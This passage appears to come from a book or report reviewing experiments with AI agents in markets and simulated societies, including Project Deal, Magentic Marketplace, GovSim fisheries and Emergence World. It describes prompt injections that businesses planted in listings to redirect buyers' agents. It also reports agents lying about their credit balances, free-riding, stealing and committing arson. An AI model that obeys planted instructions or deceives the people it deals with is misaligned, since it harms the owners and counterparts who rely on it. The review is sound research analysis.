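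This procedure produced stable results at least 86% of the time in every setting. When agents negotiated freely with randomly assigned partners, at most 60% of results were stable. Free negotiation worked better when applicants chose whom to approach, reaching 99% or 100% in a few settings but staying below 70% in most. Another procedure, in which applicants take turns in random order choosing from the remaining places, gave efficient results at least 99% of the time, compared with at most 46% for negotiation with random partners.

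The agents were also more honest than people, at least where lying could not help them. Under deferred acceptance, an applicant cannot gain by submitting a false ranking, but many people fail to see this or don't trust it. The agents ranked truthfully 95% of the time, compared with about 55% of people in an earlier experiment that used two of the same sets of preferences.

The agents behaved quite differently under the Boston mechanism, a procedure once used to assign school places in Boston. It makes every acceptance final at once, so an applicant who aims too high may find their second choice already full. The agents often submitted false rankings, and those that misreported often got a better place. Rules that reward honesty may therefore work better on agents than on people, but agents are also likely to make heavy use of loopholes that most people would overlook.

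Some of this skill may be recall of known procedures. The agents named procedures in their reasoning that the prompts had not named, so a procedure that isn't in the textbooks could give worse results. Every agent also knew everybody's preferences, which makes manipulation easier than in most real markets. The wording of the problem also affected the results. Hoshino and colleagues gave the agents mathematically identical problems about jobs, high schools and nurseries. Averaged over all the procedures, about 67% of the school and nursery results were efficient, against 60% for jobs.

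### Snowboards, ping-pong balls and books

The agents in these experiments traded using values that a program had assigned, but in December 2025 agents at Anthropic traded things that people owned. *Project Deal* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. A program called on the agents at random in a Slack channel, where they could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The employees could not intervene once trading began.

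The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. They bargained in ordinary language, with no set procedure. One agent haggled over a folding bicycle while talking like a cowboy down on his luck, as its employee had asked. Afterwards the employees exchanged the goods in person, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls. This is the clearest evidence that agents can trade on behalf of real people without supervision.

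Anthropic's experiment is weaker evidence that AI agents allocate well, because nobody knows the best possible set of deals to compare the results with. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Another was arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog and made up a story about having just moved house. The participants were volunteers who worked together, and Anthropic did not try to make the market competitive or hostile.

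Anthropic's follow-up experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), tested how well agents could predict their owners' tastes. Employees in six offices each gave away a book and sent an agent to trade for another. They also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared each ranking with the agent's. After a five-minute chat with its owner, the agent put 61% of pairs in the same order as the owner did, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. It found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because they had too little information about the people they represented. Better trading rules can't fix this, because the agents have the wrong preferences before trading starts.

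### Stronger agents get better prices

Project Deal also included an experiment that the participants didn't know about. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants exchanged goods based on the deals made in one of the all-Opus runs.

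For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so each difference was about a fifth of that. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. In one case, a seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. The average price differences may be slightly overestimated, because the agents chose their own deals and Opus may have been better at finding good ones.

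Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices in their interviews. In Project Swap, Anthropic reran the trading floors dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again made more difference than the instructions. So a better prompt may not make up for a weak agent.

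People with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. With so few people, the survey could have missed a small difference in satisfaction. Anthropic calls for more research before drawing conclusions about a whole economy.

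Still, an operator can't rely on complaints to reveal this price gap. Someone who sells a bicycle for $38 has no reason to protest unless they learn it could have sold for $65. Anthropic found the gap because it could compare parallel runs. To find it in a single live market, the operator would have to record which model each trader uses and compare prices for similar goods. A few dollars per deal may not matter in a one-week office sale, but in a persistent world the same agents would keep losing a little on every trade.

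### Businesses that write for the customer's agent

Businesses competing for customers have more reason to trick others than office colleagues do. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and building contractors in another. A customer's agent searched a directory, questioned businesses, received offers and paid for one.

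The researchers scored each purchase as

U = V × F − P

where V is what the customer's whole request is worth, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. An agent that orders the right food from a restaurant without the live music its customer asked for has wasted the customer's money. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items, and added up U over all customers to measure how well the market served them.

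When the directory returned the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. When the agents had to write their own searches and page through the results, the stronger models had lower totals, but still did better than a customer who picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu.

Lengthening the list of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (running with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better.

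One cause may be that the agents rarely waited to compare offers. In a test with three identical businesses, they accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that being first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 chose among contractors. In such a market, a business gains more by answering quickly than by improving its food or cutting its prices. An operator could remove the reward for speed by holding all offers for a fixed time and delivering them together, much as a call market does, but the researchers didn't test this.

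In some tests, businesses advertised dishonestly. Some descriptions contained invented awards, made-up customer reviews or warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others contained a *prompt injection*, text written to look like an instruction to the agent reading it. The milder version told customers' agents to always choose a particular restaurant. The stronger one announced an emergency and said that the competitors were closed or under FBI investigation.

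Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of this. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted, though the stronger injection worked on Gemini in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, injections often redirected every payment to the dishonest business. Even the invented awards and reviews led the two small models to buy from it more often. Newer models may resist better, but many worlds will contain both strong and weak agents. The owner of a weak agent would lose money because it bargains badly and because it believes the advertisements.

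### A market nobody designed

In each of these experiments, people had built most of the market before the first agent acted. Struski's and Chupilkin's programs handed out the goods, set the order of turns and carried out every agreed trade. The Microsoft market supplied a directory, a standard form for offers and a way to pay. Project Deal left the bargaining open but gave its agents a shared channel, dollars and a budget. Anthropic had also promised that the real deals would go through, so the agents didn't have to guard against a seller who took the money and kept the goods.

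Agents also traded in Project Sid, a set of simulations inside Minecraft, but there too the game already provided things to own and a way to hand them over. Hoshino and colleagues tested free negotiation, which came closest to a market without an organiser but usually did worse than the organised markets. The program still gave agents instructions for applying and accepting, and kept track of who had matched with whom.

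In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) distinguish economies that people build on purpose from those that emerge on their own. They expect present trends to lead to a vast emergent economy of AI agents, closely connected to the human one. They base this forecast on how fast people are adopting agents that make transactions, not on an experiment. Such an economy would start with money, property and contracts that people had already invented, so its appearance would not show that agents can invent them.

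To test whether AI agents can run a working market, someone would have to leave them for weeks in a world with goods and a messaging tool but no currency, price list or payment system. The agents would have to agree on something to use as money, remember who owed what, and deal with those who didn't pay. This may be hard, since Anthropic finds that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools but have trouble dealing with long-lived peers that have their own goals.

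People have run something like a working market inside someone else's virtual world, as Second Life's bankers did. If agents did the same in an unattended world, the operator might first notice a series of unexplained transfers in the logs.

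## Can AI agents make rules for themselves and keep them?

In a market that nobody designed, the traders would have to make their own rules. The case that AI agents could do this, and so form institutions of their own, rests on five premises:

1. Agents keep their goals and memories over time.
2. They gain by coordinating.
3. They can agree on rules.
4. They comply without outside force.
5. The rules outlast changes in membership.

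The argument needs all five, because a fishing limit doesn't protect fish if everyone agrees to it and then ignores it. Experiments give good evidence that agents gain by coordinating and can agree on rules. The evidence on whether they follow those rules is mixed, and there is very little evidence on what happens when members change.

### Project Sid

In 2024 the company Altera put groups of up to about 1,000 agents into the building game Minecraft. Its technical report, *Project Sid*, is now mainly of historical interest because the agents ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed. But the project was an early attempt at a whole society, and Altera published enough of its prompts to distinguish its own contributions from the agents'.

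Altera first had to stop its agents from losing track of what they were doing. An agent with no food might say it was eating a bagel, read this later in its own memory and stop looking for food. Another might promise a friend a pickaxe while a separate part of its software sent it off exploring. Altera's design ran ten modules at once, including ones for memory, goals, speech and physical skills. A central controller received a filtered summary of information from the other modules, made the main decisions and sent them back, so that an agent's words matched its actions. Another module compared the expected results of the agent's actions with the actual results.

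With this design, 49 agents collected about 320 different items in four hours, a third of all the items in the game, so they could pursue a goal for an afternoon. But Altera's *What is Project Sid?* also describes a queen who gave orders to managers, who passed them on to workers. If one agent in the chain communicated badly, the whole group drifted further and further from its goal. Emergence World, whose residents wrote constitutions over fifteen days, is a longer test of memory and goals.

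Altera put 30 agents with identical personalities in a village and gave them the shared goal of making it efficient. Within 20 minutes they had divided into farmers, miners, guards, blacksmiths and other roles. Nobody assigned these roles, but every five to ten seconds Altera prompted each agent with what the others were doing, asked it for a subgoal and told it to keep its current one unless it had achieved it. That instruction was part of the reason the roles lasted, but it was not enough on its own. When Altera removed the module that tracked other agents, the roles were neither varied nor lasting.

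In its religion experiment, Altera spread 500 agents over six towns and the countryside. Twenty of them were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion with a Flying Spaghetti Monster, and their prompts told them to convert others. The number of converts was still rising after two hours. But Altera permanently counted an agent as a convert once it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", so even an agent that named the religion while turning a priest down would have counted. The agents' own contribution is clearer in the fashions that Altera did not plant, such as ecology in one town and pranks in another.

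The evidence on trade is weaker still. Early news coverage described a merchant hub (Slashdot) and a market that used gems as currency. CryptoSlate reported that one priest became the most active trader by bribing townsfolk to convert. The technical report gives no figures on trade, but its sample settings show that Altera gave some agents gems to start with and told a builder it could buy materials from "the Merchant".

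The taxation experiment came closest to self-government. Twenty-five citizens lived under a constitution that required them to pay 20% of their belongings in tax. At a signal every two minutes, they had 20 seconds to put their payment in a community chest. There were no police. Three other agents, the influencers, campaigned for either lower or higher taxes. After five minutes the citizens gave their opinions of the constitution, and an "election manager" agent turned these into amendments. The citizens voted on each amendment. The new constitution took effect after ten minutes, and five more rounds of tax followed.

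Before the vote, citizens paid about 20% in tax whichever side was campaigning. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the vote cut the rate to between 5% and 10%, and payments fell to 9%. Pro-tax influencers had the opposite effect. When Altera froze the constitution, payments stayed level despite the campaigning, so the citizens were following the law and not just public opinion. This is evidence that the agents complied without being forced to, though only for 20 minutes and with a reminder before each payment.

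Altera supplied the constitution, the tax, the voting procedure, the timetable and the campaigners. It also supplied the new tax rate in the prompt for an anti-tax influencer, which said the tax should be around 5–10%. The agents added the opinions, the text of the amendments, the votes and the payments. Altera concedes that its agents can work within existing social structures but cannot show how democracy or money would arise from nothing, because their models learned from human knowledge.

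### Five fishermen and one lake

A fishing game called GovSim gives a cleaner test of whether agents can see what they gain by coordinating. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, had five copies of the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month has four steps:

1. Each agent privately decides how much to catch, and the program carries out all the catches at once.
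2. The program tells everyone how much each agent caught.
3. The agents talk in a group chat.
4. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than five tons are left, the lake collapses and nobody can fish there again.

If the lake holds h tons and the agents together catch x, the stock recovers as long as

2(h − x) ≥ h

so they can safely take half the fish. With a full lake that is 50 tons a month, or 10 each, which adds up to 600 tons over the 12 months of the game. Suppose each agent wants 12 tons instead. They catch 60 tons in the first month, and the remaining 40 double to 80. They catch another 60, and the remaining 20 double to 40. In the third month they take all 40, and the lake is dead. Each agent's two extra tons a month have cost the group 440 tons.

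Piatti and colleagues also used the same arithmetic in scenarios about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river. They tested 16 models in the three settings, five times each. Of the 48 combinations of model and setting, only GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo in the fishery lasted the full year in every run. Eight more lasted the year in some runs, and 38 in none. Many models emptied the lake in the first month.

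Much of this came from bad arithmetic. When the researchers asked models to choose a catch on their own, even the best model chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. They then added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups survived four months longer on average, and GPT-4o's catch in the fishery rose from 59% of the possible total to 98%. But the sentence gave the sustainable amount as a number, so the researchers had already done the hardest part of the reasoning.

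Talking also helped. Even in 2024, the better models usually agreed in their group chats on a limit at or below the sustainable level. Without the chats, they overused the resource by 22%.

Newer models do better, and most groups no longer ruin the lake at once. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher version of the fishery. Each agent needed seven units of fish per round and starved if its catch and savings fell short. With plenty of fish and no power to make laws, 72.5% of groups had at least one survivor after 12 rounds, and in 52.5% of groups no one starved. The two games differ too much for an exact comparison.

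AI agents can still overuse a shared resource when nobody tells them to protect it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes four agents that share a store of renewable electricity. Each privately aims to keep its own power on, and none is told to protect the store. In the failure it describes, the agents draw the store so low that all of them later get less electricity, although the system could have supported lasting use.

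### Laws that agents write themselves

Rehm also gave some groups the power to make laws. After each harvest, the agents could discuss a problem and write a law as a short computer program. A law could limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or exile a member. A checker ran the program on a copy of the world and sent back any errors for repair. The agents then saw a summary of the law's immediate effects and voted. If a majority approved, the world engine enforced the law automatically in every later round, so compliance did not depend on the agents.

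When fish were plentiful, law-making raised the share of groups that survived without starvation from 52.5% to 75%. This gain could be due to chance, after correction for the six such comparisons Rehm made. When the lake could no longer feed everyone, laws hardly helped, raising the share from zero to 2.5%.

In that last setting, the lake shrank until its sustainable catch was 28 units, enough for four agents at seven units each. The group had to live on savings, lose a member or starve. The agents could see the harsh solution of exiling a member and often proposed it. Across all the settings, laws whose preview named an agent for exile made up 16.9% of proposals, but voters passed only 1.6% of them, compared with 35.4% of limits on catches. Many of the exile laws were also excessive. In the shrinking lake, 91 of 118 would have removed two or more agents at once, often including the agent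 that proposed the law.

Rehm then varied how the ballot presented a single exile law. When the preview named the agent who would be exiled immediately, 8.3% of votes were in favour. Support was 54.7% when the exile would happen only in a later crisis, so that the preview showed nobody leaving. Most voters mentioned the removal when explaining their vote, so they had not simply overlooked it. They also approved their own future exile as readily as a stranger's, as long as the ballot didn't name anyone.

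Adding a single sentence to the prompt had an even larger effect on another ballot. When there were too few fish for everyone, 34% of agents accepted their own exile. This rose to 91% with a sentence about duty to the community and fell to 2.5% with one telling agents to look after themselves. Support for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points when voters were told that exile required a proven violation and a prior warning, but by only 10 points when they were told that the exiled agent would die.

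Agents can agree on rules, but whoever designs the ballot strongly influences which rules they choose. An operator, or an agent with control over the previews, could get a law passed by delaying its effects until after the vote. LambdaMOO's wizards had a similar power when they turned players' petitions into code.

Giving the group money worked better than expelling members. When Rehm started the group with a treasury of 100 units, 27.5% of groups survived the shrinking lake without starvation because the agents voted to share the money. Nearly all of these groups kept all five members. Letting the models reason for longer produced the same survival rate, but every surviving group had expelled somebody. When one agent could pass laws alone, the rate was only 15%.

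All of these agents had the same rights to the lake. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that earlier designs did not include an agent with a formal right to take everything left in a shared pool. Self-government is probably easier among agents with equal rights than in a world where one agent has that power.

### Keeping a rule when breaking it pays

Some rules need no enforcement because breaking them hurts the rule-breaker. Someone who drives on the left where everyone else drives on the right is likely to crash. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether agents form such conventions without a leader or a vote.

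In each step, a program picked two of 24 agents at random, and each agent chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five encounters and did not know they belonged to a larger group. At first they mostly failed to match. Then one letter became more common than the others, and with three of the four models the whole population was using it within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

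Even agents that seemed neutral at first came to favor one letter. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time when they had no memory, which is consistent with chance, and 56.3% of the time by their third encounter. The bias came from how they reacted to experience. Agents that had failed to match twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, next played M 85% of the time. Agents with the reverse history should have played Q just as often, but did so only 45% of the time. As the agents kept meeting, this small imbalance grew until the population usually settled on M. Testing one fresh agent would not have revealed the bias, so operators need to test groups as well as individual agents, particularly when the convention concerns something more important than a letter.

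A fishing limit or a tax is harder to maintain, because an agent that breaks the rule gains at the expense of the others. Economists study this problem with public-goods games. Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran one with seven agents over 15 rounds. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so an agent that contributes c tokens in a group of N ends up with

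20 − c + 1.6 × (total contributions) / N

If all seven contribute everything, each gets 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. But if six contribute everything and one contributes nothing, that free rider gets about 47.

The agents could protect themselves against this by joining a *sanctioning institution*, whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other. At the start of every round, each agent chose between this institution and a group without sanctions. Agents that joined were submitting to rules that they enforced themselves. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target. If all six contributors spent one token each to punish the free rider, it would lose 18, more than it had gained by cheating.

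The table shows how often agents chose the sanctioning institution, their average contribution and how often they contributed five tokens or fewer. The first row comes from the 2006 human experiment that the game is based on. Its joining rate is for the final rounds.

| Players | Joined (%) | Contribution (of 20) | Free-riding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.9 | 18.3 | near 0 at the end |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6 | 18.7 | 0 |
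| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5 | 14.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5 | 13.7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.9 | 14.9 | 0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100 | 11.1 | 0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70.5 | 12.6 | 29.5 |
| o1-preview | 47.6 | 9.2 | 51.4 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 42.9 | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| o1-mini | 28.0 | 5.4 | 69.3 |

The bottom five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Most of them often avoided the sanctioning institution, and three of the five did a lot of free-riding. In one explanation, o1-mini noted that nothing in the sanction-free group enforced cooperation and that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff. But o3-mini with medium reasoning always joined the sanctioning institution and still contributed only about half its tokens, so joining does not guarantee cooperation.

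The models that cooperated also did it differently from people. Human players punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. All the models rewarded more than they punished, and GPT-4o almost never punished. Favoring rewards works well when everyone in a group already contributes, but these results are little evidence of how such a group would deal with a determined cheat.

These results don't show that reasoning makes agents selfish in general. Piedrahita and colleagues tested o1-preview and o3-mini with high reasoning only once each, and all the models date from early 2025 or before. The agents could not talk, and the program changed their names every round, so none could build a reputation. In Rehm's fishery, longer reasoning helped groups survive. The difference may arise because better reasoning helps an agent find what benefits it. In the public-goods game that is free-riding, while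 an agent whose lake is running out of fish also saves itself by saving the group.

### When members come and go

Agents will join and leave a persistent world, so its rules must also apply to agents who never agreed to them. Piatti and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o. Four agents fished together for three months before a fifth joined. The newcomer had seen none of the earlier discussions and had instructions to maximise its own profit without caring about the others.

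Across the three settings, groups with a newcomer survived in five runs out of 15, compared with eight out of 15 in the normal game. Chance could explain a difference of three runs, but catches also became much less equal. In one of the more successful runs, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then reduced it after the others talked to it about the limit. Agents can therefore pass on a rule by explaining it, but a newcomer doesn't always follow it.

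Ashery and colleagues let a population of AI agents settle on one letter as a convention, then added agents that always played the other letter to see how many it took to overturn it. Experiments with people suggest that a committed minority of about 25% can change a convention. With AI agents, the threshold ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had started with. The 2% was in a population of 48, where one agent was enough. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured letter without outside pressure.

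An operator therefore can't assume that a rule is secure because nearly every agent follows it. If the world lets users add agents freely, someone who dislikes a convention may be able to change it by adding a few copies of one stubborn agent. The operator has to measure how many copies this takes for the model and rule in question.

Laws written as code last longer. Rehm's programs run every round, regardless of who is in the group, until the agents change them. But the world engine enforces these rules, so they survive even if no agent remembers why they exist. None of these experiments properly tested whether agents can hand down an institution by themselves, which would require replacing the members one by one until no founder was left.

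### Are the agents only replaying human institutions?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still argue that the agents made no institutions of their own, and only acted out familiar ones in roles the researchers gave them. The language models' training text covers taxes, elections and fishing quotas, and the researchers put the agents in situations where those ideas fit. Overfishing is a standard example in economics, and the game with a choice of sanctions comes from a published experiment. The Transmitter's *'Digital humans' in a virtual world*, a sympathetic account of Project Sid, notes that experimenters can prompt the agents with goals and use ChatGPT's ability to role-play to encourage interesting social behaviour.

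This is a fair description of much of Project Sid. It fits the naming experiment less well, because the agents came to prefer M over Q only after repeated meetings, so the preference is unlikely to be a human custom they had read about. The researchers still wrote the rules of the game, and Lee and colleagues add that the agents were otherwise all alike, with no interests of their own that could conflict.

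The usual reply, in line with Lee and colleagues' approach, is that an institution's effects matter wherever it came from. A law that exiles an AI fisherman removes it from the lake even if the idea for the law came from a textbook. People borrow institutions too. LambdaMOO's players did not invent petitions or arbitration, but their arbitrators could still expel someone.

The reply is right about harm, and an operator has to deal with a bad law wherever the agents got it. But knowing where good behaviour came from helps predict whether it will last. If agents pay a tax because the prompt describes a town with a constitution, they may stop when the prompt describes something else. Rehm's agents went from almost never accepting exile to almost always accepting it because of one sentence. An operator who changes the model, the prompt or the layout of a ballot should therefore test the institution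 again before leaving it to run.

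## What happened when AI agents were left alone in a town for fifteen days?

Emergence World, the town in which Flora could steal from Anchor, ran for fifteen days, whereas Altera tested its tax for twenty minutes and the fishing games lasted at most twelve rounds. In May 2026 Akkil and colleagues described what happened in five copies of the town that differed only in the language models behind the residents. In one copy all ten residents survived and committed no crimes, in another they committed 683 crimes, and in two copies everybody died.

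News reports used these results to rank AI companies by danger. The experiment gives good reason to think that the choice of model can determine whether a town succeeds or fails. It gives much less support to the two claims that made it famous, that crime destroyed one of the towns and that well-behaved agents learned to misbehave from their neighbours.

### How the town worked

All five towns had the same ten residents, each with a role such as explorer, risk researcher or conflict mediator. Each resident began with three ComputeCredits to spend on recharging. Residents could earn more in a regular contest, where they presented their recent achievements and voted on who deserved a grant. They could also ask their neighbours for credits or steal them.

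Any resident could put a proposal to the town hall. It passed if 70% of the residents voted for it, which in a full town meant the proposer and six others. A software agent that did not live in the town then carried out the decision. It could amend the constitution, add a new tool, create a new resident or delete an existing one.

As with theft, nothing enforced the laws against violence and arson. Residents could file complaints at a police station, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues studied the published logs and found that the complaints had no effect. A criminal risked only retaliation or a vote at the town hall.

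The instructions were also inconsistent about violence. The prompt listed punching and intimidating people, along with hugging and kissing them, as ways to raise a resident's Influence, then described physical violence as criminal. Anchor's role was to "manufacture productive conflict", with physical confrontations mentioned as a means. The arson tool's description reserved it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Some crime was therefore to be expected. But every town had the same text, so the text alone can't explain why the towns turned out so differently.

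Four of the towns each ran on a single model: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Google's Gemini 3 Flash or OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The fifth used all four. Akkil and colleagues chose these models over the companies' best ones because running ten agents for fifteen days is expensive. Newer models have since superseded all four. The version of Grok they used answered without reasoning first, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

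### Five outcomes

The table combines data from the paper with crime counts that Akkil and colleagues published in a blog post the same month. Where they give no exact figure for voting, the table uses their description.

| Town | Residents alive at the end | Crimes | Votes cast | Votes in favour | Articles added to the constitution | Inequality (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 | 98% | 32 | 0.48 |
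| Gemini | 10 | 683 | moderate number | 55–85% | 12 | 0.51 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | large number | about 55% | 15 | 0.59 |
| Grok | 0, within four days | 183 | few | high | 0 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

The Claude town passed twelve measures on its first day, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. In the Grok town, Blackbox punched Anchor within hours of the start, and Anchor punched back. Within 90 minutes Flora had stolen Anchor's credits, and by the end of the day five residents had broken the law. GPT-5-mini's residents made proposals, but nobody voted on them, and they neglected to keep themselves alive. Gemini's residents committed crimes steadily throughout. They also talked at length about events that had no basis in the world's records, which Akkil and colleagues call a shared hallucination.

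The mixed town was the most eventful. Flora and Mira, both running on Gemini, set fire to dozens of buildings. Mira later cast the deciding vote for its own deletion, which it described in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The vote is hard to distinguish from a model writing a dramatic exit for its character, though the blog post presents it as a milestone.

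The residents also tried to replace their dead by proposing a new member called Lux. The software agent at the town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for the arrival, and two of them published a letter of welcome. The residents had used the proposal process correctly, but the operator's system failed to add Lux, and nobody noticed the failure.

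The last column needs some care. The Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone holds the same number of credits and rises as they become concentrated in fewer hands. For a group of n, under the usual formula, its highest possible value is

1 − 1/n

which is 0.90 for ten residents but only 0.67 for three. The mixed town's 0.59 is therefore much more extreme than it looks beside the Claude town's 0.48. With three survivors, it means that one of them held about nine-tenths of the credits.

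### No crimes, and lies about money

The Claude town had the best record on crime but also the most verified lies. Typically, a resident told one neighbour after another that it had no credits left, would soon shut down and needed just one more credit, when the town's ledger showed that it still had some. An automated judge flagged suspected lies, and Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 of them by checking the ledger.

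The count of 18 includes repeats, because a lie told to five neighbours counts five times. The judge flagged 29 messages in this town, from about six episodes. Eleven of the 29 belonged to experiments in which residents deliberately spread false claims to see how others would react. The town also compares less badly with others when lies are counted per day. Grok's residents sent only four verified lies of this kind before they died, but both towns produced about one a day.

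The Claude residents never stole, but they may have lied so readily because nobody had told them not to. The starting constitution and the prompt text that Akkil and colleagues reprint forbid only violence, theft and arson. Akkil and colleagues also describe deception as breaking no explicit rule, though elsewhere they say that every town prohibited it, a claim Euronews (2026) repeated. The residents' conduct fits agents that obey specific written prohibitions and bargain hard where none applies. A second run with an explicit ban on lying would test this.

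An operator could also have exposed every false claim of poverty by showing residents each other's exact credit balances, which the world engine stores. The prompt already showed each resident the rough wealth of the others.

The 98% approval rate raises a different worry, that the town would probably pass a bad law as quickly as a good one. Akkil and colleagues regard anything above 85% as a sign that voters are approving proposals without much thought. The voting procedure inflates the figure a little, because a proposal passed automatically once six residents besides the proposer had voted for it, so the last three often had no chance to object. This probably hid little dissent. The residents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and only about seven of those votes were against. If two or three residents had opposed most proposals, some of them would have voted before the proposals passed, and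 there would have been many more votes against.

In the other towns, residents talked about corrupt deals far more often than they carried them out. Grok's residents offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues could confirm no completed bribes and only two completed vote trades, and in one of those trades the buyer got its credits back.

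### Did the neighbours change anyone's behaviour?

The best-known claim about Emergence World concerns *normative drift*, in which an agent comes to behave more like the agents around it. The evidence comes from comparing each model's crime rate (crimes as a percentage of all actions) in its own town with its rate in the mixed town.

| Model | Own town | Mixed town | Residents in mixed town | Their crimes there |
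|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% | 3 | 219 |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% | 3 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2 | 5 |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% | 2 | 3 |

Grok's rate fell by about 90% among other models, while Claude's rose from zero. Akkil and colleagues wrote in their blog post that Claude agents adopted intimidation and theft in the mixed town, and suggested that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

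One resident, Kade, committed all three crimes in the Claude figure. On the tenth day, after Flora had twice burned down Kade's home and twice burned the library, Kade intimidated Flora once and tried to get even by stealing from it twice. Kade committed no other crimes in 4,122 actions, and the other Claude resident, Lovely, committed none. Kade committed no crimes in the all-Claude town, but it took only 1,826 actions there. At its mixed-town rate, it would commit 1.3 crimes on average over that many actions, so its clean record could easily be luck. Conditions also differed, since nobody in the all-Claude town burned down Kade's home.

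Grok's fall is too large to dismiss in this way, but its roles changed as well as its neighbours. It played all ten roles in the all-Grok town but only three in the mixed town (the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist), where Gemini played the conflict-seeking Anchor. Roles can matter a great deal. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town with Grok in every role, Anchor committed 90% of the crimes in one of their studies.

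The change of roles is probably not the whole explanation, though. In the original Grok town, even Kade, the risk researcher, had a crime rate of 3.6%, so Anchor was not the only resident committing crimes. And Anchor committed only three crimes as a Gemini agent in the mixed town. A fair test would compare the same three Grok residents in both towns. The paper doesn't report this comparison, but the published logs contain the data for it.

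The paper's explanation is also inconsistent. Akkil and colleagues attribute Grok's improvement to a majority of residents who rarely broke the law, then describe the Claude pair as surrounded by a majority who often did, although these are the same residents. In fact, Flora and Mira committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 crimes (91%), and most of the others committed very few.

Agents may respond to how others treat them without adopting anyone's norms, which would be a simpler explanation for both changes. Kade retaliated when Flora burned its home. Grok's residents began feuding on their first day because Anchor returned a punch, and in the mixed town they had fewer partners who would hit back.

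The difference matters to an operator because removing one or two aggressors should restore order if agents only retaliate, but the trouble may continue without them if agents absorb their neighbours' norms. In Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), Akkil makes the stronger claim that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crime spreads in the same way. This would be better evidence of contagion because it shows which act came first, but neither the article nor the paper gives figures for it.

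### Did crime destroy the Grok town?

*Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) put Grok's 180 crimes and its extinction within four days in the same headline. IFLScience described a violent crime spree before society collapsed. Readers would naturally assume that the crime caused the collapse.

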